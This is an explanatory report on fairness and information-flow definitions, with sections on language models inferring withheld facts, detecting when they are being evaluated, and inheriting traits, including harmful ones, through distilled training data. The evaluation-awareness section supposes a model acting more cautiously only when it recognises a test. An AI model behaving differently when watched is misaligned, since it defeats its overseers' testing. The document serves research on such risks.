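On the Dutch data, the ordinary model had nearly equal error rates across groups, although a probe could often recover group membership. Removing almost all of that information increased the gap in error rates sixfold and greatly reduced accuracy. The effect was smaller on the Taiwan credit data, where the gap rose from 0.08 to 0.14. Class-conditional invariance usually did better than marginal invariance, but on the crime data it widened the gap just as much.

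These results seem to conflict with earlier evidence. Yang and colleagues closed a gap in chest X-ray diagnosis by training a model against a classifier designed to recover patients' age. Parikh and colleagues suggest that such methods often help because they remove the information only partly, which discourages a model from relying on it without destroying information the model needs. They did not repeat Yang and colleagues' experiments, so this is only a possible explanation.

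Class-conditional invariance has its own drawbacks. If patients in one group tend to have a more severe form of a disease, making all ill patients look the same across groups hides that difference from the doctor. Equalising error rates may also worsen predictions for the group that the model served best. But class-conditional invariance still holds if the disease becomes more or less common in a group, provided that ill and healthy patients in each group otherwise look the same as before. Marginal invariance may not, because it depends on the mix of ill and healthy patients.

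Both comparisons of error rates also assume that the recorded outcomes are correct. A model that reproduced the lender's past decisions exactly would have no errors in either group, and so would satisfy equalized odds, while approving 70% of group A and 40% of group B. If those decisions were discriminatory, the lender could have a good reason to accept the larger gap in measured error rates that marginal invariance produces.

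## Withheld facts in language models

A language model receives free text rather than columns of data, so a designer tries to withhold a fact by leaving it out of the prompt or removing every mention of it from the training data. The model may still act on the fact in either case, because people's writing reveals things they never state, and training examples written by another model can pass on that model's traits.

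### Personal details in ordinary writing

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave language models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked for each writer's age, sex, income, location and four other attributes. The best model, GPT-4, was right about 85% of the time and had the right answer among its top three guesses 95% of the time. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting at a junction to make a "hook turn", a way of turning across traffic that is typical of Melbourne, which suggests that the writer lives there.

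People had labelled the profiles by hand, so these scores measure agreement with human readers on details that a human could work out. Staab and colleagues also ran the comments through a commercial tool that removes personal information, and found that it gave little protection. Such tools look for items like names and addresses, not phrases like "hook turn". In *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with 18 models on about 7,800 comments that language models had written as invented people, and reached the same conclusions.

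A model can also treat people differently because of how they write. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. They showed models short texts in African American English or standard American English and asked what the writer was like, what job they might have, or whether they were guilty of a crime. In some tests, the two texts had the same meaning. The prompts never mentioned race.

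The models linked African American English with more negative adjectives and less prestigious jobs. In an imagined trial where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, they convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. Yet when prompts explicitly mentioned Black people, the newer models gave mostly favourable descriptions. Training had improved the models' descriptions of the group without removing the negative associations with the dialect.

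These experiments don't show whether a model first infers the writer's race or responds to the dialect directly. Either way, it is true that the model does not receive race as an input, but dialect, a proxy for race, makes it more likely to convict. Information-flow labels would not help, because they record only where a sentence came from.

Mentioning a person's group can also increase a model's bias. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, found bias against dialect speakers in every model they tested, both when the text was in dialect and when the prompt only stated that the person spoke a dialect. The statement had the larger effect. Leaving it out would therefore have reduced the bias in their tests, but text in dialect would still have produced some.

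### Telling a test from real use

A developer may claim that a model behaves the same whether or not someone is testing it. Here the withheld variable Z is whether the conversation is a test. If the developer deletes any line that states Z from the prompts, noninterference automatically holds for that line, but the rest of the prompt can still reveal Z.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. On the rough conversion used earlier for medical images, these scores correspond to sorting 75% and 84% of cases correctly. Models and people did better on transcripts of agents at work than on chats. Newer models have since replaced those in the study, so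 its figures are a dated estimate of what current models can do.

The researchers asked the models directly, which shows that the models could tell test prompts from real ones when prompted to. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen et al., 2025) found that linear probes could also separate the two using the representations of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. This is evidence that the representations contain the information, but it doesn't show that the model uses it.

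Deleting the label that distinguishes tests from real conversations may leave a large difference in behaviour if the model infers the same information from the content and uses it. Suppose a model answers cautiously whenever the content looks like a test, and it correctly classifies 75% of tests and 75% of real conversations. It would then be cautious in 75% of tests and 25% of real conversations, although no prompt contains a label. An experiment that adds and removes the label would not detect this difference, because it keeps the rest of the prompt fixed.

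### A preference passed on through numbers

Leaving a fact out of the training data can also fail when another model generated the data. Developers often train a *student* model on the outputs of a *teacher* model, a technique called distillation. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a teacher that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that referred to the trait, then trained a student on the rest. The student never received the instruction about owls, but it became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. They called this effect *subliminal learning*, and *Nature* published the study in April 2026.

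To check that training on numbers did not itself produce the preference, the researchers trained other students on numbers from a teacher with no favourite animal. These students chose the owl 12% of the time, compared with more than 60% for students of the teacher that preferred owls, according to *Los modelos de IA pasan «subliminalmente» rasgos no deseados*, a report on the study by the Spanish news agency EFE. Students of a teacher with harmful tendencies also picked up those tendencies, sometimes encouraging crime and violence, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

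In another control, the researchers placed the teacher's outputs in a model's prompt instead of training on them, and the trait did not transfer. The trait also did not transfer when the teacher and student came from different base models, as described in *Yapay zekâ eğitiminde "bulaşı" sorunu*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. If the numbers had contained a hidden reference to owls, other models should have been able to pick it up too.

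### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and student that start with the same parameters, θ₀. The argument is short when the student minimises squared error. Suppose the teacher acquires its trait by a small change Δ to its parameters. Its output on a number prompt x then changes by about J(x)Δ, where J(x) contains the derivatives of the output with respect to each parameter. The student starts from θ₀ and takes a small step to bring its own output closer to the teacher's. That step is proportional to J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ, and its overlap with the teacher's change is

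Δ · J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ = ‖J(x)Δ‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompts are about.

An invented model with two parameters, u and v, illustrates this. Both start at 0, the output on number prompts is u + v, and the preference for owls is v. Raising the teacher's v to 1 gives it a preference for owls and also raises its number output to 1. Training a student to match that output raises u and v equally, to ½ each, so the student acquires half of the preference. If the student is instead a different model, whose preference for owls is u − v, the same training leaves that preference at 0.

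The theorem covers one small training step and a student that sees the teacher's exact outputs. Real students take many steps and usually see only sampled text. The theorem also doesn't predict how strong a trait will be.

Syla and Li (2026) explain a different argument in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, a set of MIT lecture notes. It assumes that the log-probability of response r to prompt p under instruction s is approximately the inner product of two vectors, φ(s) and ψ(p, r). The instruction to love owls then changes the model by a vector v = φ(s) − φ(∅), where ∅ means no instruction. Number lists from the instructed teacher are, on average, more probable with the instruction than without it, so v · ψ(p, r) is positive on average. Each list typically aligns only very slightly with v, but the effect accumulates when a model is trained on thousands of lists, much as weak proxies can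 jointly reveal an applicant's group.

This argument also assumes that ψ is roughly the same in different models, which would allow traits to transfer between them. The evidence on number lists supports this assumption only weakly.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked for such a direction inside two models. They averaged the change in a model's representations when it was instructed to love an animal. When they added this average change to the model without giving the instruction, the model produced numbers that passed on the preference. Removing the change from an instructed teacher prevented nearly all of the transfer. The students' representations moved in a similar direction during training, and undoing that movement removed more than half of the acquired preference.

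The direction seems to be specific to each model. Blank and colleagues found that adding animal and emotion directions to Qwen, a model from Alibaba, made Qwen's own numbers easier to predict, while the corresponding directions in OLMo, another open model, made them harder to predict. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) provides further evidence that the connections are accidental. Adding random noise to the teacher and student's shared weights strengthened the transfer, although the noise itself barely changed the models' preferences.

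### Transfer through faithful paraphrases

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) tested ordinary sentences with controlled meanings instead of number lists, which are unusual training data. The researchers told a teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love one animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. A second model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or less or contained a word associated with the animal. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and compared it with a copy trained on paraphrases from a teacher given no such instruction.

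For dolphins and eagles, they repeated the experiment with sentences that insulted the animal. One described dolphins as vicious bullies.

| Animal | Change after unrelated sentences | Change after hostile sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 points | +18.1 points |
| Eagle | +11.1 points | +12.8 points |
| Owl | +3.6 points (could be chance) | – |
| Elephant | +2.6 points | – |
| Wolf | +2.1 points | – |

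Training on the hostile sentences passed on the preference about as well as training on the unrelated ones. Frequent mentions of dolphins do not explain this. After training on the hostile sentences, students of the neutral teacher chose dolphins 34.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% for the untrained model, and that difference could be chance. The teacher also does not seem to have softened the insults. When another model checked the paraphrases and the researchers read those it flagged, they found softened or reversed meanings in 0.3% of the dolphin sentences and 0.1% of the eagle sentences.

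The study covers one model and one kind of trait, and only two of the five animals showed a strong effect. No human readers checked the full set of paraphrases, so a subtle difference in meaning could remain. Gisler and colleagues also point out that paraphrasing hostile sentences did little to change the student's preferences, since the preference for dolphins did not fall among the neutral teacher's students.

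### An artefact of low-rank training?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on a particular training method. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheap way to adjust a model. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

B and A are thin matrices. The rank r limits how many independent directions the correction can have, and α sets its size. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights instead.

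Nief and colleagues trained Qwen on number lists at different ranks, with 10,000 examples in each dataset. Animal preferences usually transferred most strongly at a middle rank. Transfer peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, while a preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. With full fine-tuning, no animal preference transferred.

The effect also depended on the *system prompt*, the instruction that a model receives before a user's question. Qwen's default system prompt gives the model's name and maker. For rank 32, the table shows how often students of a wolf-loving teacher named the wolf. The untrained model named it 8.9% of the time.

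| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt | Tested with no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 95.7% | 13.0% |
| None | 2.3% | 18.8% | 16.0% |

When the researchers switched on the learned correction only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, most of the preference returned. When they switched it on everywhere except at that word, most of the effect disappeared. A safety test with a different system prompt could therefore miss a trait that users would encounter.

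This evidence does not refute the paraphrase study. Gisler and colleagues trained their students through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. As Nief and colleagues acknowledge, OpenAI does not disclose its method, so the students may or may not have had low-rank training. Transfer was uneven in both studies, but they differed in which traits transferred. For example, dolphins produced the largest effect in GPT-4.1 nano and none in Qwen.

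There is evidence against the claim that low-rank training is necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) observed transfer with full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, a small open model. They used plain gradient descent, which Blank and colleagues had thought could not produce the effect. Blank's team had also found no transfer under full fine-tuning, so the result seems to depend on the details of training. The best learning rate can differ between ranks, and a method that adjusts every weight may need more examples. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that even successful demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of examples.

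"Fragile" therefore describes the effect better than "artefact". The effect would matter in practice even if it required low-rank training, because commercial fine-tuning services often use LoRA.

### How much the models must share

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the teacher and student need the same starting model. They used versions of Pythia that differed in initial weights, order of training data, or both, and counted a student as a success only if its preference exceeded that of every control student. All four success rates in the table are well above chance.

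| Shared by teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain among successes |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer can therefore occur without a shared start, but the effect is then usually tiny. The last column also overstates the results for the weaker conditions because it leaves out all the failed runs. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that had damaged the student's language ability.

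Transfer between different models was stronger in another of their experiments, in which the student wrote the text and the teacher supplied its probabilities for every possible next word. Transfer occurred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The text never mentioned the animal, but the teacher's probabilities covered the whole vocabulary, including animal names. In tests that used only the teacher's ten most likely words, removing the animal names sharply reduced the transfer. The researchers had filtered the text, but the probabilities still carried direct information about the trait.

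### Filtering by influence instead of meaning

If the meaning of an example doesn't reveal its effect, a developer could try to remove the examples that most influence the trait. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods that estimate this influence from the model's gradients. When the trait was a preference for dogs in Qwen, the 10% of number tokens that the best method scored highest produced the whole effect by themselves. The method worked less well for elephants, and removing entire examples had almost no reliable effect on OLMo.

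Ignoring *divergence tokens* during training was usually more successful and largely prevented the transfer. These tokens are the places where teachers with different favourite animals would write different numbers, and they make up about a tenth of the data. But to find them, a developer needs several comparison teachers with other preferences. That is difficult when nobody knows which trait to look for, just as searching for proxies is difficult without a record of Z.

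### Where the comparison with proxies breaks down

In subliminal learning, as with redundant encoding, removing explicit references to a trait leaves other information about it in the data, because the trait changes the distribution of the teacher's numbers. Tang and colleagues demonstrated this by replacing every number in the replies with a random draw, matching only how often the teacher began a list with each number. These artificial lists preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia but only 5% to 36% in OLMo, so more of the signal in OLMo was probably in the order or context of the numbers.

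The two cases differ in where the association comes from. Any model can learn the association between postcode and group, and an auditor can confirm it from a census without access to the lender's model. No outside fact connects a list of numbers with owls. That connection depends on the weights of a particular model, and a different model may learn nothing about owls from the same list.

Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used no teacher model. They trained models on random numbers but left selected numbers out of the training objective, and this changed which animal the models named as their favourite. The most effective numbers differed between models, even those built by the same recipe with different random seeds. These numbers could not be proxies for an animal in the usual sense, because they came from a random number generator,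 not from a model that preferred that animal. Long and Paulo describe the result as preliminary and do not know why it happens.

Some transfers do fit the proxy account. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models* (2025), Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues passed positive feelings about subjects such as Catholicism, New York City and Ronald Reagan between different model families through normal-looking text. According to Gisler and colleagues, that text still contained associations with the subject after filtering. These associations are not specific to one model, so a reader or a separate classifier might find them.

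Race differs from one applicant to the next, so a researcher can train a probe on the rows of a table. In the number experiments, one teacher produced the whole dataset, so its trait is the same in every row. Detecting the trait requires comparing the dataset with another or examining the teacher. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced the data and testing that model directly. This test is useful but incomplete, because in Tang and colleagues' experiments, teachers with about the same measured preference passed on very different amounts of it, depending on where the statements of preference had appeared in the teachers' own training documents.

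## Independence stated over information

A lender that says its model does not depend on race could mean only that the model does not use the race column, or that it does not use any information about race, including what it could learn from other inputs.

1. The concern is that decisions respond to the content of Z, such as the fact that an applicant belongs to group B, and not to the particular column that records it.
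2. That content can reach the model through any input correlated with Z, or through several inputs together.
3. A channel claim covers one named input and leaves the others unrestricted.

If all three are true, a claim that addresses the concern has to cover information about Z, whichever input carries it.

The evidence from loans, X-rays and written text supports the second premise, and the third follows from what a channel claim is. The first is open to dispute, and Tschantz collects several legal writers' views on it. Prince and Schwarcz, and separately Feldman and colleagues, argue that a proxy can produce the outcomes that a ban on using the protected trait was meant to prevent. Westreich and Grimmelmann hold that employers may not do indirectly what they may not do directly. Alexander and Cole are less sure, because they think the law forbids even statistically accurate discrimination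 partly because the open use of a trait like race reinforces hostile attitudes. An unnoticed proxy does not have that effect, so they hesitate to condemn it until someone discovers it. On their view, a channel claim would cover a good part of what matters.

Sometimes a claim of independence should clearly be about the channel, that is, whether an input can affect the output. German employers deduct wage tax using a government program that also calculates church tax and therefore needs each employee's religion. Teuber and Beckert checked whether religion could affect the wage tax as well, perhaps through a programming error. The program's 35 inputs have far too many combinations to test one by one, so they analysed the code of the 2015 to 2023 versions with a tool called Joana and showed that religion had no influence on the wage tax. Nobody would require wage tax to be statistically independent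 of religion, a stronger condition that would fail if Catholics and Protestants had different average incomes.

A car insurance example illustrates how leaving gender out of a model can fail to remove its effect. An insurer wants to charge aggressive drivers more but cannot observe aggressiveness directly. It can observe engine power, which depends on both aggressiveness and gender. If the insurer uses engine power alone, 36% of drivers would get a different decision had their gender been different. If it also uses gender, it can correct for the difference in engines, and no decision would change. The second model violates noninterference, which the first satisfies, but it is the only one that removes the effect of gender on who pays more.

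### Four candidate definitions

The claim that the decision carries no information about Z has several exact versions. Let D be the model's decision and R one of its representations.

**Independent outputs.** I(D;Z) = 0. This is demographic parity.

A model's output D is independent of group membership Z, given the admissible variables A, when I(D;Z | A) = 0. The admissible variables are those through which the designer accepts that groups may differ. Equalized odds is the case where A is the true outcome, such as whether a borrower repays.

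**A bounded representation.** I(R;Z) ≤ ε, for some stated number of bits ε. The bound carries over to any decision made from R alone. For two groups of equal size, a standard inequality converts it into a limit on the difference between their approval rates:

gap ≤ √(2 ln 2 × ε) ≈ 1.18 √ε.

A bound of only 0.01 bits therefore allows a gap of almost 12 percentage points. To guarantee a gap of at most 5 points this way, the designer would need a bound below 0.002 bits.

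**Usable information.** Mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, point out that an encrypted message has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does, although nobody without the key can read it. They therefore define information relative to a set 𝒱 of predictors that the observer is able to use. Each predictor f gives a probability to every value of Z, either after seeing R or after seeing nothing (∅). The remaining uncertainty is the best average score that any of them achieves:

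H_𝒱(Z | R) = min over f in 𝒱 of E[−log₂ f[R](Z)].

Usable information is the improvement that R makes possible,

I_𝒱(R → Z) = H_𝒱(Z | ∅) − H_𝒱(Z | R).

The set 𝒱 must include predictors that ignore R and can output any prediction available with R, which ensures that usable information is never negative. If 𝒱 contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. If 𝒱 contains only linear predictors of a certain kind, usable information is proportional to R², the share of variance that a linear regression explains. Concept erasure aims for guardedness, which means that usable information is zero for a stated set of predictors.

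Usable information, unlike mutual information, depends on which variable is used to predict the other. Xu and colleagues give the example of one-way functions in cryptography, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes conditional usable information as the information an observer can use beyond what another variable already provides. An auditor could use this conditional form to ask what a representation adds to the admissible variables.

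A claim about usable information has to specify the observer, meaning the family of models trying to extract that information. Xu and colleagues used three datasets common in fairness research to test whether representations trained to hide a sensitive attribute from one family of neural networks also hid it from others. The representations usually hid the attribute well from the family they were trained against, but the other families could recover more information about it.

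### Precedents in security and privacy

Computer security had an information-level definition by 1986, when David Sutherland proposed *nondeducibility*. Halpern and O'Neill, in *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems*, state it in terms of possible worlds. Let g(w) be what the secret user knows in world w, and h(w) what the public user sees. No information flows between them if, for every pair of worlds w and w′, there is a world w″ with

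g(w″) = g(w) and h(w″) = h(w′).

If every secret is compatible with every observation, the observer can never rule out any secret. *On Reductions from Multi-Domain Noninterference to the Two-Level Case* (2016) credits Sutherland as the first to address information flow in nondeterministic systems, which Goguen and Meseguer's original definition of noninterference did not cover.

Nondeducibility is a weak condition. It holds between postcode and group in the lender's data because both groups have members in both postcodes, so a postcode never rules out either group. Yet a North postcode raises the probability of group A from 50% to 90%. Claude Shannon's 1949 definition of secrecy in cryptography, which Halpern and O'Neill describe as a probabilistic strengthening of Sutherland's, is stricter. It requires an observation to leave the observer's probability for each secret unchanged. This is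 ordinary statistical independence, which the lender's data do not satisfy.

What an observer can deduce also depends on knowledge from outside the system. A census, for example, tells an outsider what the lender's postcode reveals. In another example, a machine displays 1 if a secret user's bit differs from a random bit and 0 if they match. Either secret bit is compatible with either display, but a secret user who sees the random bit first can choose inputs that make the display show any message, and an observer who knows about this arrangement can read it. *The Complexity of Synchronous Notions of Information Flow Security* (2014) sets out Wittbold and Johnson's stricter condition, *nondeducibility on strategies*, under which the set of possible displays must be the same whatever strategy the secret user follows.

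Correlation causes the same problem for differential privacy. Its basic form guarantees that changing one person's record multiplies the probability of any published result by at most e^ε, where ε is now the privacy setting. With ε = 0.1, that factor is about 1.11. Suppose ten relatives in a medical database either all have a hereditary condition or all lack it. Learning whether one of them has it means distinguishing two databases that differ in ten records, and the guarantee allows a factor of e^(10 × 0.1), or about 2.72. The guarantee for one record still holds, because it compares databases in which the other nine records stay fixed, much as noninterference keeps the postcode fixed while the group changes.

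### Five banks and six criteria

The four banks described earlier show how much these criteria differ, but distinguishing all of the criteria requires a fifth bank. This bank reads a field that records whether an applicant lives in a white or a Black district, adds a point for a white district, then subtracts that point, and makes offers to everyone with high interest in a loan.

The criteria about representations apply here to each bank's "record", meaning whatever its program reads. The banks that use zip codes store them as two binary digits, with w₁ as 00, w₂ as 11, b₁ as 01 and b₂ as 10. The admissible variable is interest in a loan, and the limited observer can use only linear predictors.

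| Criterion | Explicit use | Inferred use | No use | Masked use | Cancelled use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noninterference from the race field | fails | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| No proxy use | fails | fails | passes | fails | fails |
| Offers independent of race | fails | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| Offers independent of race, given interest | fails | fails | passes | fails | passes |
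| Record has no information about race | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Record has no usable information about race | fails | passes | passes | passes | fails |

Every pair of rows differs in at least one column, so no two criteria always agree. The masked bank's offer rates are equal overall but not among people with the same level of interest. The cancelled bank treats the groups alike on both measures, but has proxy use only because of how its program is written.

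The third bank's record contains a full bit of information about race, although the bank treats both groups identically. The bank makes offers wherever the first digit is 0, and that digit by itself is independent of race. If the bank stored only the first digit, it would pass all six criteria without changing any decision. A claim that a representation is independent of race therefore depends on which representation the auditor examines.

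In the last row, the digits of a zip code reveal race only through whether they match, as in the parity example, so a linear observer cannot predict race from them. The second bank passes this test even though it makes offers to every white applicant and no Black applicants. Limiting the observer is suitable when the concern is that someone will read Z from stored data, but it gives no assurance about a decision-maker whose program can detect patterns that the observer cannot.

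### A claim about one population

Whether a decision carries information about Z depends on who applies. Tschantz imagines a feature that is uncorrelated with race worldwide, strongly correlated with it in the United States, uncorrelated in Georgia and strongly correlated in Atlanta. In the example, a firm markets a hiring model worldwide, but most of its customers are in Atlanta. An auditor could truthfully report that the feature is a proxy for race or that it isn't, depending on which of these populations the auditor measured.

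A designer cannot solve this problem by requiring decisions to be independent of group in every population, because only a model that gives everyone the same decision would meet that requirement. Suppose a blind model gives different decisions for two sets of inputs, x₁ and x₂. In a population where everyone in group A has x₁ and everyone in group B has x₂, the decision reveals the group exactly.

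Assuming that inputs are independent can change which of two models appears fairer. Teuber and Beckert compared a loan program that uses only a credit score with one that also requires a higher score from older applicants. Their measure, the *fairness spread*, takes the difference in treatment between the most and least favoured groups when everything else is fixed, and averages it over the population. When age and credit score were independent, the first program had a spread of 0 and the second 0.20. They then assumed that older people live in areas that raise their scores, and allowed the scores to change with age. The spreads became 0.27 for the first program and 0.23 for the second, whose stricter rule for older applicants partly offset their advantage.

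In practice, whoever claims independence can name the population the claim covers and check the claim again when that population changes. Noninterference avoids this extra work because it leaves out how common each combination of inputs is, but without those frequencies nobody can work out how often each group gets a loan.

### Legitimate predictors and admissible variables

Strict independence of outputs would forbid some useful predictions, such as predicting sickle cell anaemia from the genetic test mentioned earlier, because the test's results are associated with race. The conditional definition can permit this prediction if the test result is the admissible variable. The prediction may then differ between people with different results, but not between people of different races with the same result.

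Conditioning can also make a requirement stricter, as the masked bank shows. In an everyday example from Tschantz, the language someone speaks at home becomes a much stronger sign of being an immigrant once the country they live in is known. Neither unconditional nor conditional independence therefore guarantees the other.

Someone still has to decide which variables are admissible, which is arguably a value judgement. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* notes that American law does not treat hairstyle as a proxy for race, even where the two are highly correlated, because people choose their hairstyle. It is debatable whether people choose their postcode in the same sense, and the answer changes the result. When Teuber and Beckert treated postcode as an acceptable reason for a difference, the spread of the program that uses only the credit score fell from 0.27 back to 0.

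A channel claim also depends on a judgement about which inputs are admissible. Let A be the full set of inputs X that a blind model receives. Once X is fixed, the model's decision D cannot vary with Z, so I(D;Z | X) = 0 and the model passes. Testing a blind model by noninterference therefore treats every remaining input as admissible without anyone having to defend that choice, whereas writing down a shorter list makes the choice visible.

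The conditions on the list must be chosen carefully, because a bad one can allow any amount of discrimination. The relaxed version of noninterference described earlier, in which a designer sorts cases into classes, has this defect. Teuber and Beckert originally claimed that it implied equal decision rates within each class, but withdrew the claim in a correction after Marco Favier sent them a counterexample. Suppose the lender puts group A applicants in North and group B applicants in South into one class, and everyone else into another. Changing only an applicant's group then always changes the class, so the relaxed rule doesn't restrict the program. A program that approves all of group A and refuses all of group B satisfies it. This is possible because the classes are defined using the protected attribute.

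### Association without use

Statistical dependence does not show that one thing influenced another. In 1990, McLean raised this objection to information-based definitions of security. His example was a computer that must record every change to a public file in a secret audit log before making the change. The public file then depends statistically on the earlier contents of the secret log, but no secret has leaked, because both copies come from what the public user typed. He concluded that a real breach requires causal as well as statistical dependence.

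His proposed repair was to condition on everything public that came before. If L_t is what the public user can see at time t, and H_s and L_s are the earlier secret and public histories, the system is secure only if

p(L_t | H_s, L_s) = p(L_t | L_s).

This repair arguably removes the false alarm about the audit log, although McLean did not claim that it would handle every such case. But the lender's North-only model also satisfies the corresponding equation, because once the postcode is known, knowing the group does not help predict the decision. The repair treats the postcode as public history, so it no longer detects that the postcode is a proxy for the group.

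A better reply is to separate claims about information from claims about use. A difference in approval rates between groups is a fact about results, and an auditor who wants to know the mechanism needs to run an intervention or inspect the program. Equal rates do not establish the mechanism either, as the masked bank shows. Independence of a representation is more informative. If a representation R contains no information about Z, and the later steps use only R, then no result they compute can be associated with Z, so none can be a proxy for it. The converse does not hold, since many X-ray models contained a great deal of information about a patient's sex but made almost no use of it.

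### From a channel claim to an information claim

The two kinds of claim can be combined. Suppose that a model receives only X. Once X is known, Z gives no further information about the decision, so I(Z;D | X) = 0. The information that X and D together have about Z can be split up in either order:

I(Z;X) + I(Z;D | X) = I(Z;D) + I(Z;X | D).

The second term on the left is zero, and the last term on the right is never negative. Therefore

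I(D;Z) ≤ I(X;Z).

The *data-processing inequality* states that no calculation on data can increase their mutual information with something else. If a model receives only the remaining inputs X, and X contains at most k bits of information about the removed input Z, then the model's decisions also contain at most k bits about Z. This limit applies to every model that reads only X, however complicated, including models that have not yet been trained.

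For the lender, X is the postcode and the bound is 0.53 bits. Without the channel claim, the bound would be the 1 bit in the group column, so deleting the column lowered it by a little under half. The model that approves only North reaches the new bound, because its decision determines the postcode exactly and I(Z;X | D) is therefore zero. By the earlier conversion, 0.53 bits limits the gap in approval rates to 86 percentage points, and the actual gap is 80.

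The bound may also be far above the information the decisions actually carry. If the lender approved applicants at random with probabilities of 67% in North and 43% in South, the decisions would carry only about 0.03 bits. The third bank's offers carry no information, although their ceiling is a full bit. A high ceiling shows only that the channel claim does not rule out a large disparity.

The result requires X to include everything that reaches the model, such as the time of an application or a risk score from an outside firm that knows the applicant's group. The bound must cover all these inputs together, because in the parity example each input alone has zero bits about Z but the pair has one. Any random numbers the model uses must not depend on Z. The result applies most directly to new applicants, because a model trained on records that included the group column may retain information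 about the people in those records, which would be another route from their Z to its output.

The bound must also be on mutual information. Xu and colleagues show that usable information does not obey the data-processing inequality, because computation can make information easier to use, as decryption does. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this is consistent with the ordinary theory because a computed feature contains no new information, although a limited observer can get more out of it. In the parity example, a linear observer gets nothing from the two coins but gets the whole bit from a model that outputs 1 when they differ. An auditor who tried only linear probes on the lender's inputs could therefore find nothing even if the model's decisions identified every applicant's group.

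## What can be tested, bounded or proved

Anyone with the list of inputs can check whether a model receives Z. An auditor needs the program's code to prove noninterference from a named input or rule out proxy use, because testing a live system from outside cannot establish either with certainty. Claims about information require data on Z, and the amount needed depends mainly on how many different values the decision or representation can take.

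### Yes-or-no decisions

Suppose an auditor has a random sample of 10,000 applicants from each group, with the group recorded correctly, and runs a model that approves or refuses each one. Let p_A and p_B be the true approval rates and n the number of applicants per group. The standard error of the measured gap is

√[p_A(1 − p_A)/n + p_B(1 − p_B)/n].

Since p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, the standard error is at most √(0.5/10,000) = 0.0071. The true gap lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured gap in about 95% of samples, so the margin of error is at most 1.4 percentage points. With the invented lender's 1,000 applicants per group, it could be as high as 4.4 points.

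This calculation assumes that sampling errors follow a bell curve, which is a good approximation for samples of this size unless the rates are very close to 0% or 100%. Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021), in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, give a formula that avoids the approximation. For a rule fixed in advance, the true gap exceeds the measured gap by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

n ≥ −2 ln[(1 − √(1 − δ))/2] / ε².

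With 10,000 people per group and δ = 5%, ε is 3.0 points. Reducing it to 1.4 points would take about 45,000 people per group.

An auditor can also test whether a gap is larger than chance would explain. In a permutation test, the auditor shuffles the group labels many times and counts how often the resulting gap is at least as large as the real one. Shah and Peters (2018) note in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that such tests control the rate of false alarms for any kind of data.

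These methods can support a claim such as "the gap is below two points", but only for the population the sample came from. None of them can show that the gap is exactly zero.

### Successful and failed probes

A successful probe is strong evidence that a representation contains information about Z. If the two groups are equally large and a probe identifies the group correctly for 85% of new cases, the representation carries at least 1 − H(0.85) ≈ 0.39 bits about Z. The probe's guess can also be used as a yes-or-no decision. A lender that approved exactly the people whom the probe assigned to group A would create a gap in approval rates of 2 × 0.85 − 1, or 70 percentage points.

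One probe's failure to recover a protected attribute doesn't show that other probes would fail. Balunović's team used three methods from other researchers to train encoders that hide a protected attribute of the people in census records. They trained each encoder to defeat one kind of probe. They then tested the encoders from one method, LAFTR, with a larger network, and those from the other two with probes that used some simple preprocessing.

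| Encoder | Accuracy of the probes it was trained against | Accuracy of a different probe |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Forgetting | 66.7% | 74.5% |
| LAFTR | 72.1% | 84.6% |
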